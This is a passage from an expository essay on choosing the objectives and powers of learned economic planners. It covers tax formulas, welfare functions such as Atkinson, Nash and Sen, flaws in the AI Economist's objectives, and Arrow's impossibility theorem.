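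The method also had trouble in a richer game, the Coin Game, which Baumann used in the later thesis. A red and a blue player collect coins on a grid of nine squares. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. If both take every coin they can, they average zero. Over five training runs of 250,000 episodes each, the planner raised the total above zero but never achieved full cooperation. In one run a player ended up well below zero, worse off than if both had taken every coin they could. Maximising the sum of payoffs does not discourage this outcome if the other player gains more than the first one loses.

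### Dividing a shared fund

A planner that only divides a common fund has less power, because it can't redistribute the coins that players keep. It also can't overspend. In the public goods game where the players started with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, equal shares discouraged the richest player from contributing, and proportional shares preserved the inequality.

The planner can mix the two rules. If it pays out a fraction p of the fund in proportion to contributions and the rest equally, each contributed coin returns 1.6p + 0.4(1 − p) coins to its giver. This exceeds 1 when p is above one half, so everyone then does best to contribute everything. With p just over one half, the players end with about 11.2, 4.8, 4.8 and 4.8 coins, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.38 to 0.19.

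A planner that also sees what each player started with can lower the Gini coefficient further, to about 0.14. It does this by paying only players who contribute everything, giving the richest just over 10 coins and the others almost 5.2 each. The richest player can't be pushed below 10 coins, because it could have kept that much by contributing nothing. The fund is the same size, so the extra equality comes entirely from the added information. However, the rule is no longer anonymous, because a player who gives 2 coins gets 5.2 back if poor and nothing if rich.

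These sums treat each round separately. If the fund is a pool that has to regrow between rounds, the planner must also consider how much each round's payments leave for later rounds.

### Taxing income in brackets

An income tax gives the planner still less control over individuals, because the planner must set one schedule for all of them. The schedule consists of marginal rates, each applying only to income within its bracket. If the rate is 10 per cent on the first 50 coins and 40 per cent on anything above, someone who earns 60 coins pays 5 on the first 50 and 4 on the last 10, or 9 in all. Their marginal rate is 40 per cent, but they pay only 15 per cent of their income.

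Zheng and colleagues balance the budget in Gather-Trade-Build by refunding the tax equally. If three other people earn 20 coins each, they pay 2 each, the total tax is 15, and everyone gets 3.75 back. The top earner ends with 54.75 coins and the others with 21.75. The refund also weakens the tax in a group this small, though the effect would be negligible in a country of millions. The top earner pays 0.40 on one more coin but gets a quarter of that back, so the effective rate is 30 per cent.

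The planner in that simulation chooses among 21 rates, from 0 to 100 per cent, for each of seven brackets. None of the 1.8 billion possible schedules can subsidise earnings. In Mirrlees's model this restriction does no harm, because the best marginal rate is never negative. But *The Case for a Progressive Tax* (Diamond and Saez, 2011) recommends subsidising the earnings of low-income families, which a planner with a minimum rate of zero cannot learn to do. The paper recommends this because low earners respond to taxes mainly by deciding whether to work at all.

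### From a welfare weight to a tax rate

*Using Elasticities to Derive Optimal Income Tax Rates* (Saez, 2001) found the best top tax rate by looking for the point at which a small increase no longer helps. In Diamond and Saez's figures for the United States, the top 1 per cent of taxpayers had incomes above about $400,000 and an average income of $1.2 million. Suppose the planner raises the tax rate on income above $400,000 by one percentage point.

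If nobody changed their behaviour, these taxpayers would pay an average of $8,000 more each, which is 1 per cent of $800,000. This is the mechanical gain. The taxpayers lose the same $8,000, so the net gain depends on how much their loss counts. Let G be their welfare weight, the value of a dollar in their hands relative to a dollar of public revenue. The net gain is then $8,000 × (1 − G).

Against this stands the behavioural loss. People who keep less of each extra dollar report less income, and the government loses the tax on the income that disappears. The size of the loss depends on the elasticity of income, e, and on the tax rate already in force. At a high rate, one more percentage point takes a larger share of what people still keep, and each dollar they no longer earn would have brought in more tax. The best rate is the one at which the behavioural loss equals the net gain:

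τ = (1 − G)/(1 − G + a·e)

Here a is the average income of those above the threshold divided by that average minus the threshold, so a = 1.2/(1.2 − 0.4) = 1.5. A larger a means a thinner top tail, with less income above the threshold to tax at the higher rate.

Diamond and Saez take e = 0.25 as a mid-range estimate. If the planner gives no weight to extra consumption by top earners, G = 0 and the rate is 1/1.375, or about 73 per cent. At that rate people keep 27.3 cents of an extra dollar. Losing one of those cents is a cut of 3.7 per cent, which lowers reported income by about 0.9 per cent, or $11,000. The tax lost on that $11,000 is $8,000, which equals the mechanical gain.

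If G = 0.5, the net gain is only $4,000 and the rate is 0.5/0.875, or about 57 per cent. At that rate, a one-point increase lowers reported income by $7,000, which costs the government $4,000 in tax. The income distribution and the elasticity are the same in both calculations, so the difference of 16 percentage points comes entirely from the value placed on a rich person's dollar.

Diamond and Saez think G is close to zero. If utility is logarithmic, an extra dollar for someone at the average income of the top 1 per cent is worth 3.9 per cent as much as one for the median family, and including this lowers the optimal rate by about a percentage point. The actual top rate at the time, with all taxes combined, was 42.5 per cent. To defend that rate, someone who accepts their facts would need a G of 0.72, while someone who shares their values would need an elasticity of about 0.9. Two people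 can therefore agree on a tax rate for different reasons, or disagree about it without knowing whether they dispute the facts or the values.

The estimates are uncertain too. Saez had used a value of about 2 for a, based on wages from 1992 and 1993, which would give a top tax rate of 67 per cent instead of 73. Diamond and Saez mention a study that found an elasticity of 0.57 for taxable income but only 0.17 for income before deductions. With G = 0 and a = 1.5, those elasticities give rates of 54 and 80 per cent. The gap between the elasticities suggests that much of the response came from deductions rather than from people working less. A government can narrow deductions and enforce its rules, while a planner that controls only tax rates has to take the loopholes as given, so the elasticity depends partly on the planner's other powers.

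Saez's work also helps explain why the rates in Mirrlees's tables fall at high incomes. Most simulations in that tradition assumed very few people at the top of the skill distribution. In the American wage data, the average income above a threshold was about twice the threshold for almost any threshold in the upper tail, even $30 million.

The same reasoning applies to lower brackets, with G as the average weight of everyone above the income in question, because a higher rate in a low bracket takes money from all of them. Zheng and colleagues used this version as a benchmark for their learned planner. It assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't change other people's incomes, which is false when agents trade with one another.

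### Promises the planner would like to break

If the planner may revise its taxes instead of setting them once, a new problem appears even when its objective never changes. Suppose an agent can spend effort worth 6 coins gathering materials this year. Next year it can build a house from them with almost no further effort and be paid 10 coins. At a promised tax rate of 20 per cent, the agent would keep 8 coins, so gathering is worthwhile. But once the agent has the materials, a planner whose objective is revenue does best to raise the rate to 90 per cent, because the agent will still build the house to keep 1 coin. An agent that foresees this won't gather materials, so the planner collects no revenue.

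Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this problem is general. They defined a consistent policy as one that is best at each date, given what people have already done and that later policies will be chosen the same way. Such a policy can be worse than a fixed rule even if everyone agrees on the objective and the policymakers know exactly what their actions will do. One of their examples is a flood plain where a government would prefer that nobody built houses. If houses go up, its best response is to build dams to protect them, and people build there because they know this.

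The problem arises even though a policymaker in this theory considers the whole future, because it can't change the decisions people already made in expectation of today's policy. Kydland and Prescott later pointed out that the same thing happens in tax problems with no uncertainty. A planner that solves its problem again after the first period, taking past decisions as given, arrives at a plan that contradicts the original one.

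A trained planner with a fixed policy has a kind of commitment. Its tax rates may change every year, but the rule that produces them doesn't, so agents can learn what to expect. Retraining the planner each year on the latest behaviour removes that commitment. Kydland and Prescott examined a similar routine, in which economists estimate how people behave, choose the best policy for that behaviour, and start again when people adapt. In most of their examples, this routine settled on a consistent but inferior policy, and in some it never settled and made the economy less stable.

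One remedy is to forbid revision, but a rule fixed in advance may fit badly if conditions change unexpectedly. The planner must also enforce the rule even when breaking it would raise measured welfare. Patents are a familiar compromise. Letting everyone copy an existing invention would be efficient, but inventors need some assurance beforehand, so Kydland and Prescott treat the length of protection as the policy choice.

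Frequent revision also encourages people to move income to whichever year has the lower rate. Diamond and Saez recall that American executives rushed to exercise stock options in 1992, before the top tax rate rose in 1993. Even a fixed schedule can encourage this if it taxes each year separately. If the rate is 40 per cent on the first 50 coins and 10 per cent above that, someone who earns 50 coins in each of two years pays 40 in total, while someone who earns 100 in one year and nothing in the other pays 25. Zheng and colleagues' agents learned to shift income between years this way, though not under a schedule whose rates rose with income. Mirrlees thought that an ideal tax would depend on lifetime income, which would remove the advantage of shifting but require the planner to keep a much longer record.

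### One schedule or many

Individual schedules bring the planner closer to the full optimum, because anything that predicts earning power helps it to tax ability instead of effort. Mirrlees suggested intelligence tests, reasoning that people want high scores for prestige and so would not often fake low ones. He also listed a person's degrees, address, age and colour as possible clues to earning power. A planner that maximises welfare would use all of them if it could, because its objective does not distinguish acceptable clues from discriminatory ones.

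Diamond and Saez reject such policies on other grounds. They discuss a proposal to tax height, which also predicts earnings, and call it socially unacceptable because it violates horizontal equity, the principle that people in the same position should be treated alike. Standard models leave this principle out. Zheng and colleagues require their tax schedule to be anonymous, and warn that richer data could make individual taxation possible, which they think needs serious debate.

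Tax rules that are formally anonymous may still single out individuals in a small economy. The study's planner observes each agent's holdings and last year's income by name. In the version with four agents, only the most skilled agent earned enough to reach the second-highest bracket, so that bracket's rate was in effect a tax on that agent alone. A designer who wants real anonymity would have to use more agents or hide the names from the planner.

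Better information doesn't always help a planner either, if it can't commit to ignoring what it learns. In the example of the two people with eight hours a day, the planner might see and remember their first-year incomes. If the skilled person earns 20 coins, the planner can infer their skill and order them to work five hours for 12 coins from then on. They can avoid this by earning only 4 coins in the first year. The planner's memory gives the skilled person a reason to produce less, and everyone might be better off if the planner deleted its records.

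Baumann and colleagues recommend designing artificial agents so that their intentions are as transparent as possible, which would make them easier for a planner to steer. Applied to people, that would mean surveillance. The agents in Gather-Trade-Build lose no utility when the planner watches them, so their welfare scores can't measure the value of privacy. Before training begins, a designer who values privacy therefore has to restrict what the planner can observe.

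## Writing the welfare function

After deciding what the planner can do and observe, the designer must choose a welfare function for it to maximize. Training rewards the planner only for raising this function's value, so if giving someone a coin doesn't raise it, the planner isn't rewarded for doing so.

Economists have a few standard families of formula, and a single example is enough to separate them. Suppose a planner can bring about any of these three distributions of coins among four people:

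A = (10, 20, 30, 140)

B = (30, 35, 40, 45)

C = (25, 40, 55, 60)

A has the largest total, 200 coins against 150 for B and 180 for C. The poorest person does best in B. For now, we assume that everyone works equally hard in all three, so only the coins differ.

### Three tests for a formula

The first test of a welfare function is the Pareto principle, which requires the function's score to rise whenever someone gains and nobody loses. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for engineers who automate the sharing of road space, water or grid capacity, uses a weaker version that applies only when everyone gains. Some formulas pass this version but fail the stricter one.

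Anonymity, when applied to a welfare function, means that the score stays the same if two people swap places. The third test is the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, named after the British economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. If a richer person gives coins to a poorer one and remains at least as rich, the score should rise. (A weaker version says only that it should not fall.)

These tests are enough to rank some distributions without choosing a specific formula. The comparison uses running totals, calculated by adding up the coins from the poorest person upwards. If one distribution's running totals are never lower than another's, and at least one is higher, every function that passes all three tests ranks that distribution higher. The running totals are 10, 30, 60, 200 for A; 30, 65, 105, 150 for B; and 25, 65, 120, 180 for C. Each distribution has a higher running total than each of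 the others at some point, so functions that pass all three tests can still rank different distributions first.

### Sums

The simplest function is the sum of everyone's coins, W = Σ Cᵢ, which ranks A highest. It passes the Pareto and anonymity tests but satisfies only the weak version of the transfer principle, because a transfer leaves the total unchanged.

Adding up utilities instead of coins gives the poor more weight, and how much more depends on how curved the utility function is. With the utility function from Gather-Trade-Build (η = 0.23, no labour), the totals are 91.7 for A, 91.3 for C and 79.3 for B. A planner maximising this total would therefore still narrowly choose A, the most unequal distribution.

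A weighted sum, W = Σ ωᵢCᵢ, lets some people count for more. If the first person has a weight of 3 and the others 1, the scores are 220, 210 and 230, so C scores highest. The weights belong to particular people, so the function fails anonymity. Swapping the first and fourth people in A raises its score from 220 to 480. The function also fails the transfer principle, since moving a coin from a poor person with a weight of 1 to a rich person with a weight of 3 raises the score. Hall and colleagues see a use for unequal weights where people have different entitlements or where one "agent" represents several people, such as a household.

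### Functions that bend

Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, argued that the usual inequality measures contain value judgements that nobody has stated, and that it is better to start from an explicit welfare function. The function that carries his name is

W = Σ Cᵢ^(1−ε)/(1 − ε), or Σ ln Cᵢ when ε = 1

This has the same shape as isoelastic utility, but ε describes how heavily the planner penalizes inequality, whereas η describes how much a person values an extra coin. The scores are easier to read when converted to an equally distributed equivalent, the number of coins per person that would give the same score if everyone had the same amount. With ε = 2, the equivalent for A is 21.0 coins, although its average is 50. The equivalents for B and C are 36.7 and 40.1.

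A is best when ε is below about 0.24, C from there to about 3.7, and B above that. The function passes all three tests for any positive ε, so a designer can't use the tests to choose ε.

Prioritarian functions apply a concave function f to each agent's utility rather than to its coins, giving W = Σ f(uᵢ), where f increases at a diminishing rate. They give extra weight to people who are badly off, on top of the greater utility that a poor person gets from a coin. In a simulation, this has a practical advantage over raising η because f appears only in the planner's objective and so does not change how agents behave under a given tax. If the utilities include labour, f also gives priority to someone who is badly off because of exhausting work.

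The Nash product multiplies everyone's coins together. It gives A a score of 840,000, B 1,890,000 and C 3,300,000, the same ranking as Atkinson's function with ε = 1. A 10 per cent gain counts equally whoever gets it, so 1 more coin for someone with 10 is worth as much as 14 more for someone with 140. The function passes all three tests as long as everyone has some coins. If anyone has none, the product is zero however many the others have.

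Multiplying utilities can fail badly because utilities can be negative. Every agent in Gather-Trade-Build starts with no coins and a utility of about −1.3. The product of four such utilities is 2.8, and it rises to 16 if all four fall to −2, so a planner with this objective would at first be rewarded for making everyone worse off. The usual remedy is to multiply the agents' gains over a benchmark that is worse for everyone than any available outcome. The choice of benchmark can then change the ranking. If only B and C are available and the benchmark is 24 coins for each agent, the products of the gains are 22,176 for B and 17,856 for C, which reverses their ranking.

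### The poorest person, and everyone in order

Maximin, W = min Cᵢ, depends only on the worst-off person and ranks B first. If the person with 140 coins in A lost 110 of them, the score would stay at 10, so maximin fails the strict Pareto principle. It is also insensitive to transfers that don't involve the poorest person. Leximin fixes both problems by comparing the poorest people first, then the second poorest if there is a tie, and so on. Under leximin, any gain at the bottom, however small, still outweighs any loss higher up.

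Leximin is awkward for a learned planner because, when coins can be divided without limit, no formula turns its ranking into a single number to train on. A designer could use Atkinson's function with a high ε as a substitute. Maximin does provide a single number, but the Rawlsian option that Zheng and colleagues listed in 2020 uses the utility of the agent with the fewest coins, who may not be the worst off. For example, an agent with 120 coins who has built four more houses than an agent with 100 coins has the lower utility, 42.1 against 43.7, if their other work was the same.

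The last family gives weights to ranks instead of people. Sen (1976), in *Real National Income*, proposed judging a country by its average income multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient. For four people, this comes to

W = (7C₁ + 5C₂ + 3C₃ + C₄)/16

where C₁ is the smallest income and C₄ the largest. The scores are 25.0 for A, 34.4 for B and 37.5 for C. The measure passes all three tests. The weights go with positions, so nobody gains importance from their name, and moving a coin down the ranking always moves it to a larger weight.

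Sen's measure values the transfer of a coin by the ranks of the giver and the receiver, regardless of the gap between them. In A, the richest person has 110 more coins than the third-poorest, and the second-poorest has 10 more than the poorest. Sen's measure gives equal value to moving a coin from the richer to the poorer person in either pair. Under the Nash product, the transfer to the poorest person raises welfare almost twice as much as the transfer to the third-poorest.

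| Function | A | B | C | Pareto principle | Transfer principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 200 | 150 | 180 | Passes | Indifferent |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 (coins each) | 21.0 | 36.7 | 40.1 | Passes | Passes |
| Nash product (fourth root) | 30.3 | 37.1 | 42.6 | Passes | Passes |
| Maximin | 10 | 30 | 25 | Indifferent to gains above the bottom | Indifferent to transfers above the bottom |
| Average × (1 − Gini) | 25.0 | 34.4 | 37.5 | Passes | Passes |

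Inequality measures do not belong in this table on their own. Like the Gini coefficient, several others, including the coefficient of variation, can rank an outcome higher even when it is worse for everybody, as Hall and colleagues show. Sen's measure avoids this by multiplying by the average.

### What the planner must be able to compare

These functions also differ in how much a designer must know about people. Suppose the first person's well-being had been recorded on a scale ten times finer, so that 10, 30 and 25 became 100, 300 and 250. The sums would be 290, 420 and 405, so B would rank first instead of A. The Nash products would all be ten times larger, so C would still rank first. A designer who uses the sum must be sure that one unit of well-being means the same for everyone.

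Hall and colleagues turn this into a procedure. First decide which comparisons between people are meaningful, then see which functions remain:

- If differences are comparable, so that one person's gain can be set against another's loss, the weighted sum remains.
- If the designer can tell only who is worse off, and also accepts the transfer principle, maximin remains.
- If nothing is comparable between people, but each person's gains can be measured on that person's own scale from a benchmark, the Nash product remains.
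- Functions like Sen's need both levels and differences to be comparable.

Without a benchmark, the third case has no acceptable answer, because a few further conditions rule out every function except dictatorial ones, which rank outcomes by one person's interests alone.

One example is a power grid that cannot take all the electricity its customers' solar panels produce, so the operator has to cut some owners' output. If every owner loses the same amount from each unit cut, the operator can minimise the total cut. If the losses differ in ways the operator can't check, maximising the Nash product is safer, because the result doesn't depend on the scale used to measure each owner's losses.

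The designer of a simulation writes the agents' utility functions, and so determines how one agent's utility compares with another's. In Gather-Trade-Build, all agents share one formula, which treats a coin or an hour of effort the same way for every agent. This is true of the program by design, but it is an assumption about the people the agents represent.

### Equality times productivity

The planner in *The AI Economist* trains on one of two objectives. Zheng and colleagues build the first from a rescaled Gini coefficient:

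equality = 1 − (N/(N − 1)) × Gini

The factor N/(N − 1) makes equality range from 0, when one agent owns everything, to 1, when all agents own the same amount. The score is equality multiplied by productivity, the total number of coins. For A, the Gini coefficient is 0.5, so equality is one third and the score is 66.7. B scores 133.3, and C has the highest score, 140.

The product sounds like a compromise between two goals, but it is a rank-weighted sum in disguise. Put the agents in order from the poorest (k = 1) to the richest (k = N) and add up the gaps between all pairs. Agent k is the richer one in k − 1 pairs, where its coins count as a plus, and the poorer one in N − k pairs, where they count as a minus. The gaps therefore add up to Σ(2k − N − 1)Cₖ, and dividing by N times the total gives the Gini coefficient. Substituting this into the product gives

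equality × total = Σ Cₖ − Σ(2k − N − 1)Cₖ/(N − 1) = (2/(N − 1)) × Σ(N − k)Cₖ

With four agents, the weights are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. For C, that makes 50 + 53.3 + 36.7 = 140, as before.

The richest agent's coins add nothing to the score. If the agent with 140 coins in A threw away 110 of them, the total would fall from 200 to 90 but the score would stay at 66.7, because the rise in equality would exactly cancel the fall in productivity. The objective therefore fails the strict Pareto principle, but it satisfies anonymity, the transfer principle and Hall and colleagues' weaker version of the Pareto principle.

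This makes the richest agent a source of revenue for the planner. Refunding one coin of tax equally among the four agents adds a quarter of each agent's weight to welfare, or 1 point in total. Collecting that coin subtracts nothing if it comes from the richest agent, two thirds of a point if it comes from the second-richest, and 2 points if it comes from the poorest. The planner still has a reason to keep the richest agent working, but only because that agent pays taxes and buys wood and stone from the others.

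Sen's measure differs only by the factor N/(N − 1). *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* defines the Sen mean as the expected value of the smaller income when two people are drawn independently at random, which equals average income times one minus the Gini coefficient. The same person can be drawn twice, so the richest person's income sometimes counts. Zheng and colleagues' score is N times the same expectation when the two people must be different. The richest agent never has the smaller income in such a pair, so that agent's income doesn't count. Giving the richest agent another 100 coins in A would raise Sen's measure from 25 to 31.25 but leave the AI Economist's score unchanged.

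In a large population the two measures are almost the same. The richest 1 per cent still have an average weight of only 0.01 relative to the population as a whole, so Saez's formula for the top tax rate gives almost the rate that raises the most revenue.

The product also leaves out labour. Suppose four agents have 1,000 coins each, and each builds another house for 10 coins at a labour cost of 2.1. The extra coins add about 2.04 to each agent's utility, so all four end up slightly worse off, yet the planner's score rises from 4,000 to 4,040. If the Pareto principle is about utility rather than coins, the objective fails even the weak version. The agents wouldn't choose to build those houses unless something pushed them to, but the omission still affects how the planner compares two tax schedules, because its score doesn't count the effort that one saves over the other.

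One would expect a planner whose objective leaves out labour to be more reluctant to discourage work than one that counts utility. In simulations with ten agents, Zheng and colleagues found lower tax rates overall under this objective than under their other one. But the two objectives also weight agents differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out labour.

### Utilities weighted by inverse income

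The other objective does include labour. Zheng and colleagues call it utilitarian, but it is a weighted average of utilities, with each agent's weight proportional to 1/Cᵢ and the weights summing to 1. An agent with 50 coins gets twenty times the weight of one with 1,000. With labour left out, the objective scores A at 11.4, B at 19.5 and C at 20.7, so in this example it looks like another reasonable way to favour the poor.

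The trouble comes from the weights, which change when incomes do. Take two agents with 50 and 1,000 coins and no labour. Their utilities are 25.11 and 263.86, their weights are 20/21 and 1/21, and the score is

(20 × 25.11 + 263.86)/21 ≈ 36.48

Now give the richer agent another 100 coins. Its utility rises to 284.05, but the weights become 22/23 and 1/23:

(22 × 25.11 + 284.05)/23 ≈ 36.37

The score has fallen even though one agent is better off and the other is unchanged. The gain shifted weight from the high-utility agent to the low-utility one, which lowered the average by more than the gain itself raised it. The score would have dropped even if the poorer agent had also received a tenth of a coin, so the objective fails the weak Pareto principle too.

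With two agents and no labour, once the richer agent has about eleven times as many coins as the poorer one, every further coin it receives lowers the score. This limit depends on η. With logarithmic utility, it would be a ratio of only 3.6. If utility were linear in coins (η = 0), there would be no limit, because the score would be the harmonic mean of the incomes minus 1, and the harmonic mean is Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent with ε = 2. Neither inverse-income weighting nor concave utility causes the problem alone, but the combination can reward a planner for keeping an agent poorer even when nobody else benefits.

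The objective can also fail the transfer principle when there are more than two agents. Three agents with 10, 1,000 and 2,000 coins score 11.08. If the richest gives 500 coins to the second, leaving both with 1,500, the score falls to 11.02. The objective satisfies anonymity.

The first version of the paper, from 2020, gives the weights as 1/Cᵢ without scaling them. Taken literally, that would be much worse, because each agent would contribute its utility divided by its coins to the score, and this falls once the agent has more than about 7 coins. Four agents with 10 coins each would score 2.5, while four with 1,000 each would score 1.1. In that version, Zheng and colleagues used inverse-income weights only to compare tax systems, and trained the planner on equality times productivity.

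In the main text of the 2022 version, Zheng and colleagues describe the weights as the inverse of income before tax, but the formula in the methods section uses the coins an agent holds, which include refunds and exclude tax already paid. Under that formula, the planner changes the weights every time it redistributes. The agents also start with no coins, so the printed formula divides by zero at the first step, and the program must contain some rule to prevent this. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to find both the definition used and this rule in the code, which is in Salesforce's *Foundation + AI Economist* repository, read-only since November 2023.

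### Weights without a function to maximise

A planner can reasonably give a poor person's coin twenty times the weight of a rich person's, but it is a mistake to put such weights into a score and then reward the planner for changes in the weights. Saez and Stantcheva avoid this mistake in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* (2013 working paper, revised version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2016) by not maximising a function. They start with a weight gᵢ for each person, which is the value society places on giving that person one more dollar. To judge a small budget-neutral tax change, they multiply each person's gain or loss in money by that person's current weight and add up the results. The change is worth making if the total is positive. A tax system is locally optimal if no small budget-neutral change gives a positive total.

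In the example with 50 and 1,000 coins, an extra coin for the richer agent then counts as a gain of 1/21 instead of a loss. As long as no weight is negative, a small change that benefits someone and harms no one never counts as a loss. Saez and Stantcheva warn that a function with changeable weights inside it lacks this protection, because a reform that slightly lowered everyone's utility could still look good if it raised the weights.

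Reinforcement learning rewards the planner for any change in its score, including one that comes from the weights, so it can't apply their test directly. For simple inverse-income weights there is an easy way out. One more coin raises ln C by 1/C, so a planner that maximises the sum of logarithms, or equivalently the Nash product, already gives each coin its inverse-income weight and satisfies the Pareto principle. If the weight is meant to apply to gains in utility, as in the AI Economist, a coin is worth C^(−0.23) × 1/C = C^(−1.23), and the matching function is Atkinson's with ε = 1.23. (Labour would need separate treatment.)

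Income-based weights can also become extreme. An agent with 10 coins has a hundred times the weight of one with 1,000. A proposal for weighted cost–benefit analysis from Equitable Growth (2025), an American research organisation, limits the weights to between 0.2 for the richest and 5 for the poorest, to avoid giving the impression that costs and benefits to most of the population scarcely matter.

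Saez and Stantcheva designed their approach mainly for concerns that a function of utilities leaves out, such as the idea that people have some claim to what they earned. Suppose people have the incomes in A and taxes don't affect how much anyone earns. A planner that adds up utilities, with an extra coin worth less to richer people, taxes away all income and gives each person 50 coins. Saez and Stantcheva instead let a person's weight fall with the coins they keep and rise with the tax they pay. If paying one more coin in tax raises the weight as much as keeping one coin fewer, the weights are equal at a tax rate of 50 per cent, and the four people end up with 30, 35, 40 and 95 coins. If the weight depends only on tax paid, the best tax rate is zero.

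Weights can also depend on what someone would have done under a different policy. Suppose a job pays 1 and the tax on it, including lost benefits, is 0.4. Someone who finds working as bad as losing 0.8 stays at home, but would work if there were no tax or benefits. Someone who finds it as bad as losing 1.2 would not take the job in either case. Both have the same income, so a sum of utilities treats them alike. A society that objects to supporting the first person but not the second could give the first a weight of zero, which lowers the best tax rate and the benefits it pays for.

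Putting the weights into a function would also go wrong here. Cutting the tax to 0.1 would send the first person to work, which would bring their utility into the total. The planner would get credit for all of that utility instead of just the small improvement in the person's life.

Saez and Stantcheva's welfare weights can also express horizontal equity, the principle behind the objection to taxing height. Suppose two groups differ in how strongly they respond to taxes, and the government needs a fixed amount of revenue. Minimising the damage would mean taxing the less responsive group more. Saez and Stantcheva give all the weight to whichever group faces the higher rate, so different rates are acceptable only if they help that group. If the responsive group has an elasticity of 1, a rate of 50 per cent raises the most revenue from it. If a common rate of 40 per cent raises enough revenue,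 both groups should pay it. If the common rate would have to be 60 per cent, cutting the responsive group's rate to 50 per cent raises more revenue, so the government can lower the other group's rate too and both groups gain.

This flexibility limits the test to small steps. A planner at A can use it to check whether to move a little towards C. The test can't rank tax systems that no small change can improve, whereas a welfare function can. Saez and Stantcheva also prove that for any such system, there are fixed weights on utilities that make it satisfy the usual conditions for an optimum, but one has to find the system first to work out the weights.

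That suggests training in rounds. In each round, the weights would stay fixed while the planner and the agents learn, then be recalculated from the new outcome. This would repeat until the weights stopped changing. Within each round, the planner would maximise an ordinary weighted sum and could gain nothing by manipulating the weights. The weights are not guaranteed to converge, and if they did, the result might depend on their initial values.

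## Why no calculation can settle which welfare function is right

The sum of coins ranks distribution A highest, maximin ranks B highest and the Nash product ranks C highest. Better data or a faster computer would not help to choose among the three functions, because all three are calculated from the same coin counts. They differ in how much one person's gain matters compared with another's, and economists have disagreed since the 1930s about whether economics offers any basis for that comparison.

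### Comparing one person with another

Many economists once thought a calculation could settle which welfare function is right. The more a person has of something, the less they value one more unit. These economists concluded that a pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving it from the rich person to the poor one raises total utility, as long as production doesn't fall.

Robbins (1932) accepted the premise but denied that the conclusion followed. The premise concerns one person's choices, which others can observe. If two economists disagree about whether someone prefers one thing to another at given prices, they can ask, or watch what the person buys. But if they disagree about whether someone with £1,000 a year gets more satisfaction from a little extra than someone with £2,000, they have no such test. Both people may claim the greater satisfaction, and testing their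 blood, Robbins wrote, "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". No observation would show which of them is right.

Robbins imagined a visitor who insists that members of his own caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one. Evidence can't refute his claim, even if we find it hateful. A planner that accepted it and added up logarithmic utilities would give each member of the higher caste ten coins for every coin it gave a member of the lower. Democracies assume instead that people in similar circumstances have an equal capacity for satisfaction. Robbins accepted that assumption as a convenience or a moral standard, but not as a scientific finding. Zheng and colleagues make this assumption too when they give every agent in Gather-Trade-Build the same utility formula.

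Robbins added that even a proof that some policy raises total satisfaction would not show that anyone ought to adopt it. Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, argues that such reasoning can't support the very strong separation Robbins proposed between ethics and economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, Robbins explained in 1981 that he had meant to label comparisons between people as value judgements, and that economists still needed to make them. That milder claim is hard to dispute, and it is enough to make the designer responsible for the choice of welfare function.

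Some economists tried to avoid comparing one person's welfare with another's. In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor proposed calling a change an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they don't. A policy that brings a rich person 100 coins and costs a poor person 50 passes this test. But if the rich person pays the compensation, the Pareto principle already approves the change, and if not, the poor person is still 50 coins worse off. The test can also approve both a change and its reversal.

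### Putting the values in the open

Abram Bergson, a Harvard graduate student then publishing under his birth name, Burk, gave a more lasting answer. *A Reformulation of Certain Aspects of Welfare Economics* (Burk, 1938) set out general conditions for maximum welfare and compared them with those earlier economists had used. The idea, which Paul Samuelson developed further, was to write welfare as W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)), where x describes the whole state of society. Facts about people and production determine which states are possible and what each person thinks of them, while the shape of W makes the value judgements explicit.

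An economist can then work out what follows from values that he or she doesn't share. If W rises whenever anyone's utility does, the best state must be Pareto efficient, but which efficient state is best depends on the rest of W. A learned planner's results are conditional in the same way. They show which tax to choose if you hold the values the planner was given and people respond as the simulated agents do. In *Abram Bergson*, a memoir of his lifelong friend, Samuelson credits Bergson with separating ethical judgements from testable claims more clearly than Robbins did.

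### Arrow's theorem

Bergson's function depends on value judgments, and in a democracy the natural source of those judgments is the citizens. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow asked whether any rule could turn citizens' rankings of social states into one consistent ranking for society.

Majority voting can't always settle the question. Suppose three voters rank three tax schedules from best to worst. The first ranks them P, Q, R; the second Q, R, P; and the third R, P, Q. Majorities then prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P, so whichever schedule they pick, a majority would rather have another one.

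Arrow showed that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. His conditions for an acceptable rule were these:

1. It gives a consistent ranking for every set of individual rankings that could plausibly arise.
2. If an option rises in someone's ranking and nothing else changes, it doesn't fall in society's.
3. Society's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. (This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.)
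4. No ranking of two options is fixed in advance, whatever people want.
5. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become society's.

No rule satisfies all five if there are at least three options. The proof for two people is short.

First, society must follow unanimous preferences. By condition 4, society prefers P to Q for some rankings. By condition 2, moving P to the top of both people's lists can't reverse that. By condition 3, only how each person orders P and Q affects society's choice between them, so society prefers P to Q whenever both people do.

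Next, suppose person 1 prefers P to Q, person 2 prefers Q to P, and society prefers P to Q. By condition 3, society must prefer P to Q whenever they disagree in this way. Now let person 1 rank the options P, Q, R and person 2 rank them Q, R, P. Society prefers P to Q by assumption and Q to R because both people do, so to be consistent it must prefer P to R. Only person 1 prefers P to R, so person 1 also wins disagreements about that pair. Repeating the argument with other rankings extends this to every pair, which makes person 1 a dictator.

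So society must be indifferent between any two schedules on which people disagree. Suppose person 1 ranks the schedules P, Q, R and person 2 ranks them R, P, Q. Both prefer P to Q, so society does too. They disagree about Q and R, so society is indifferent between those. It must therefore prefer P to R. But they also disagree about P and R, so society must be indifferent between those as well, which is a contradiction.

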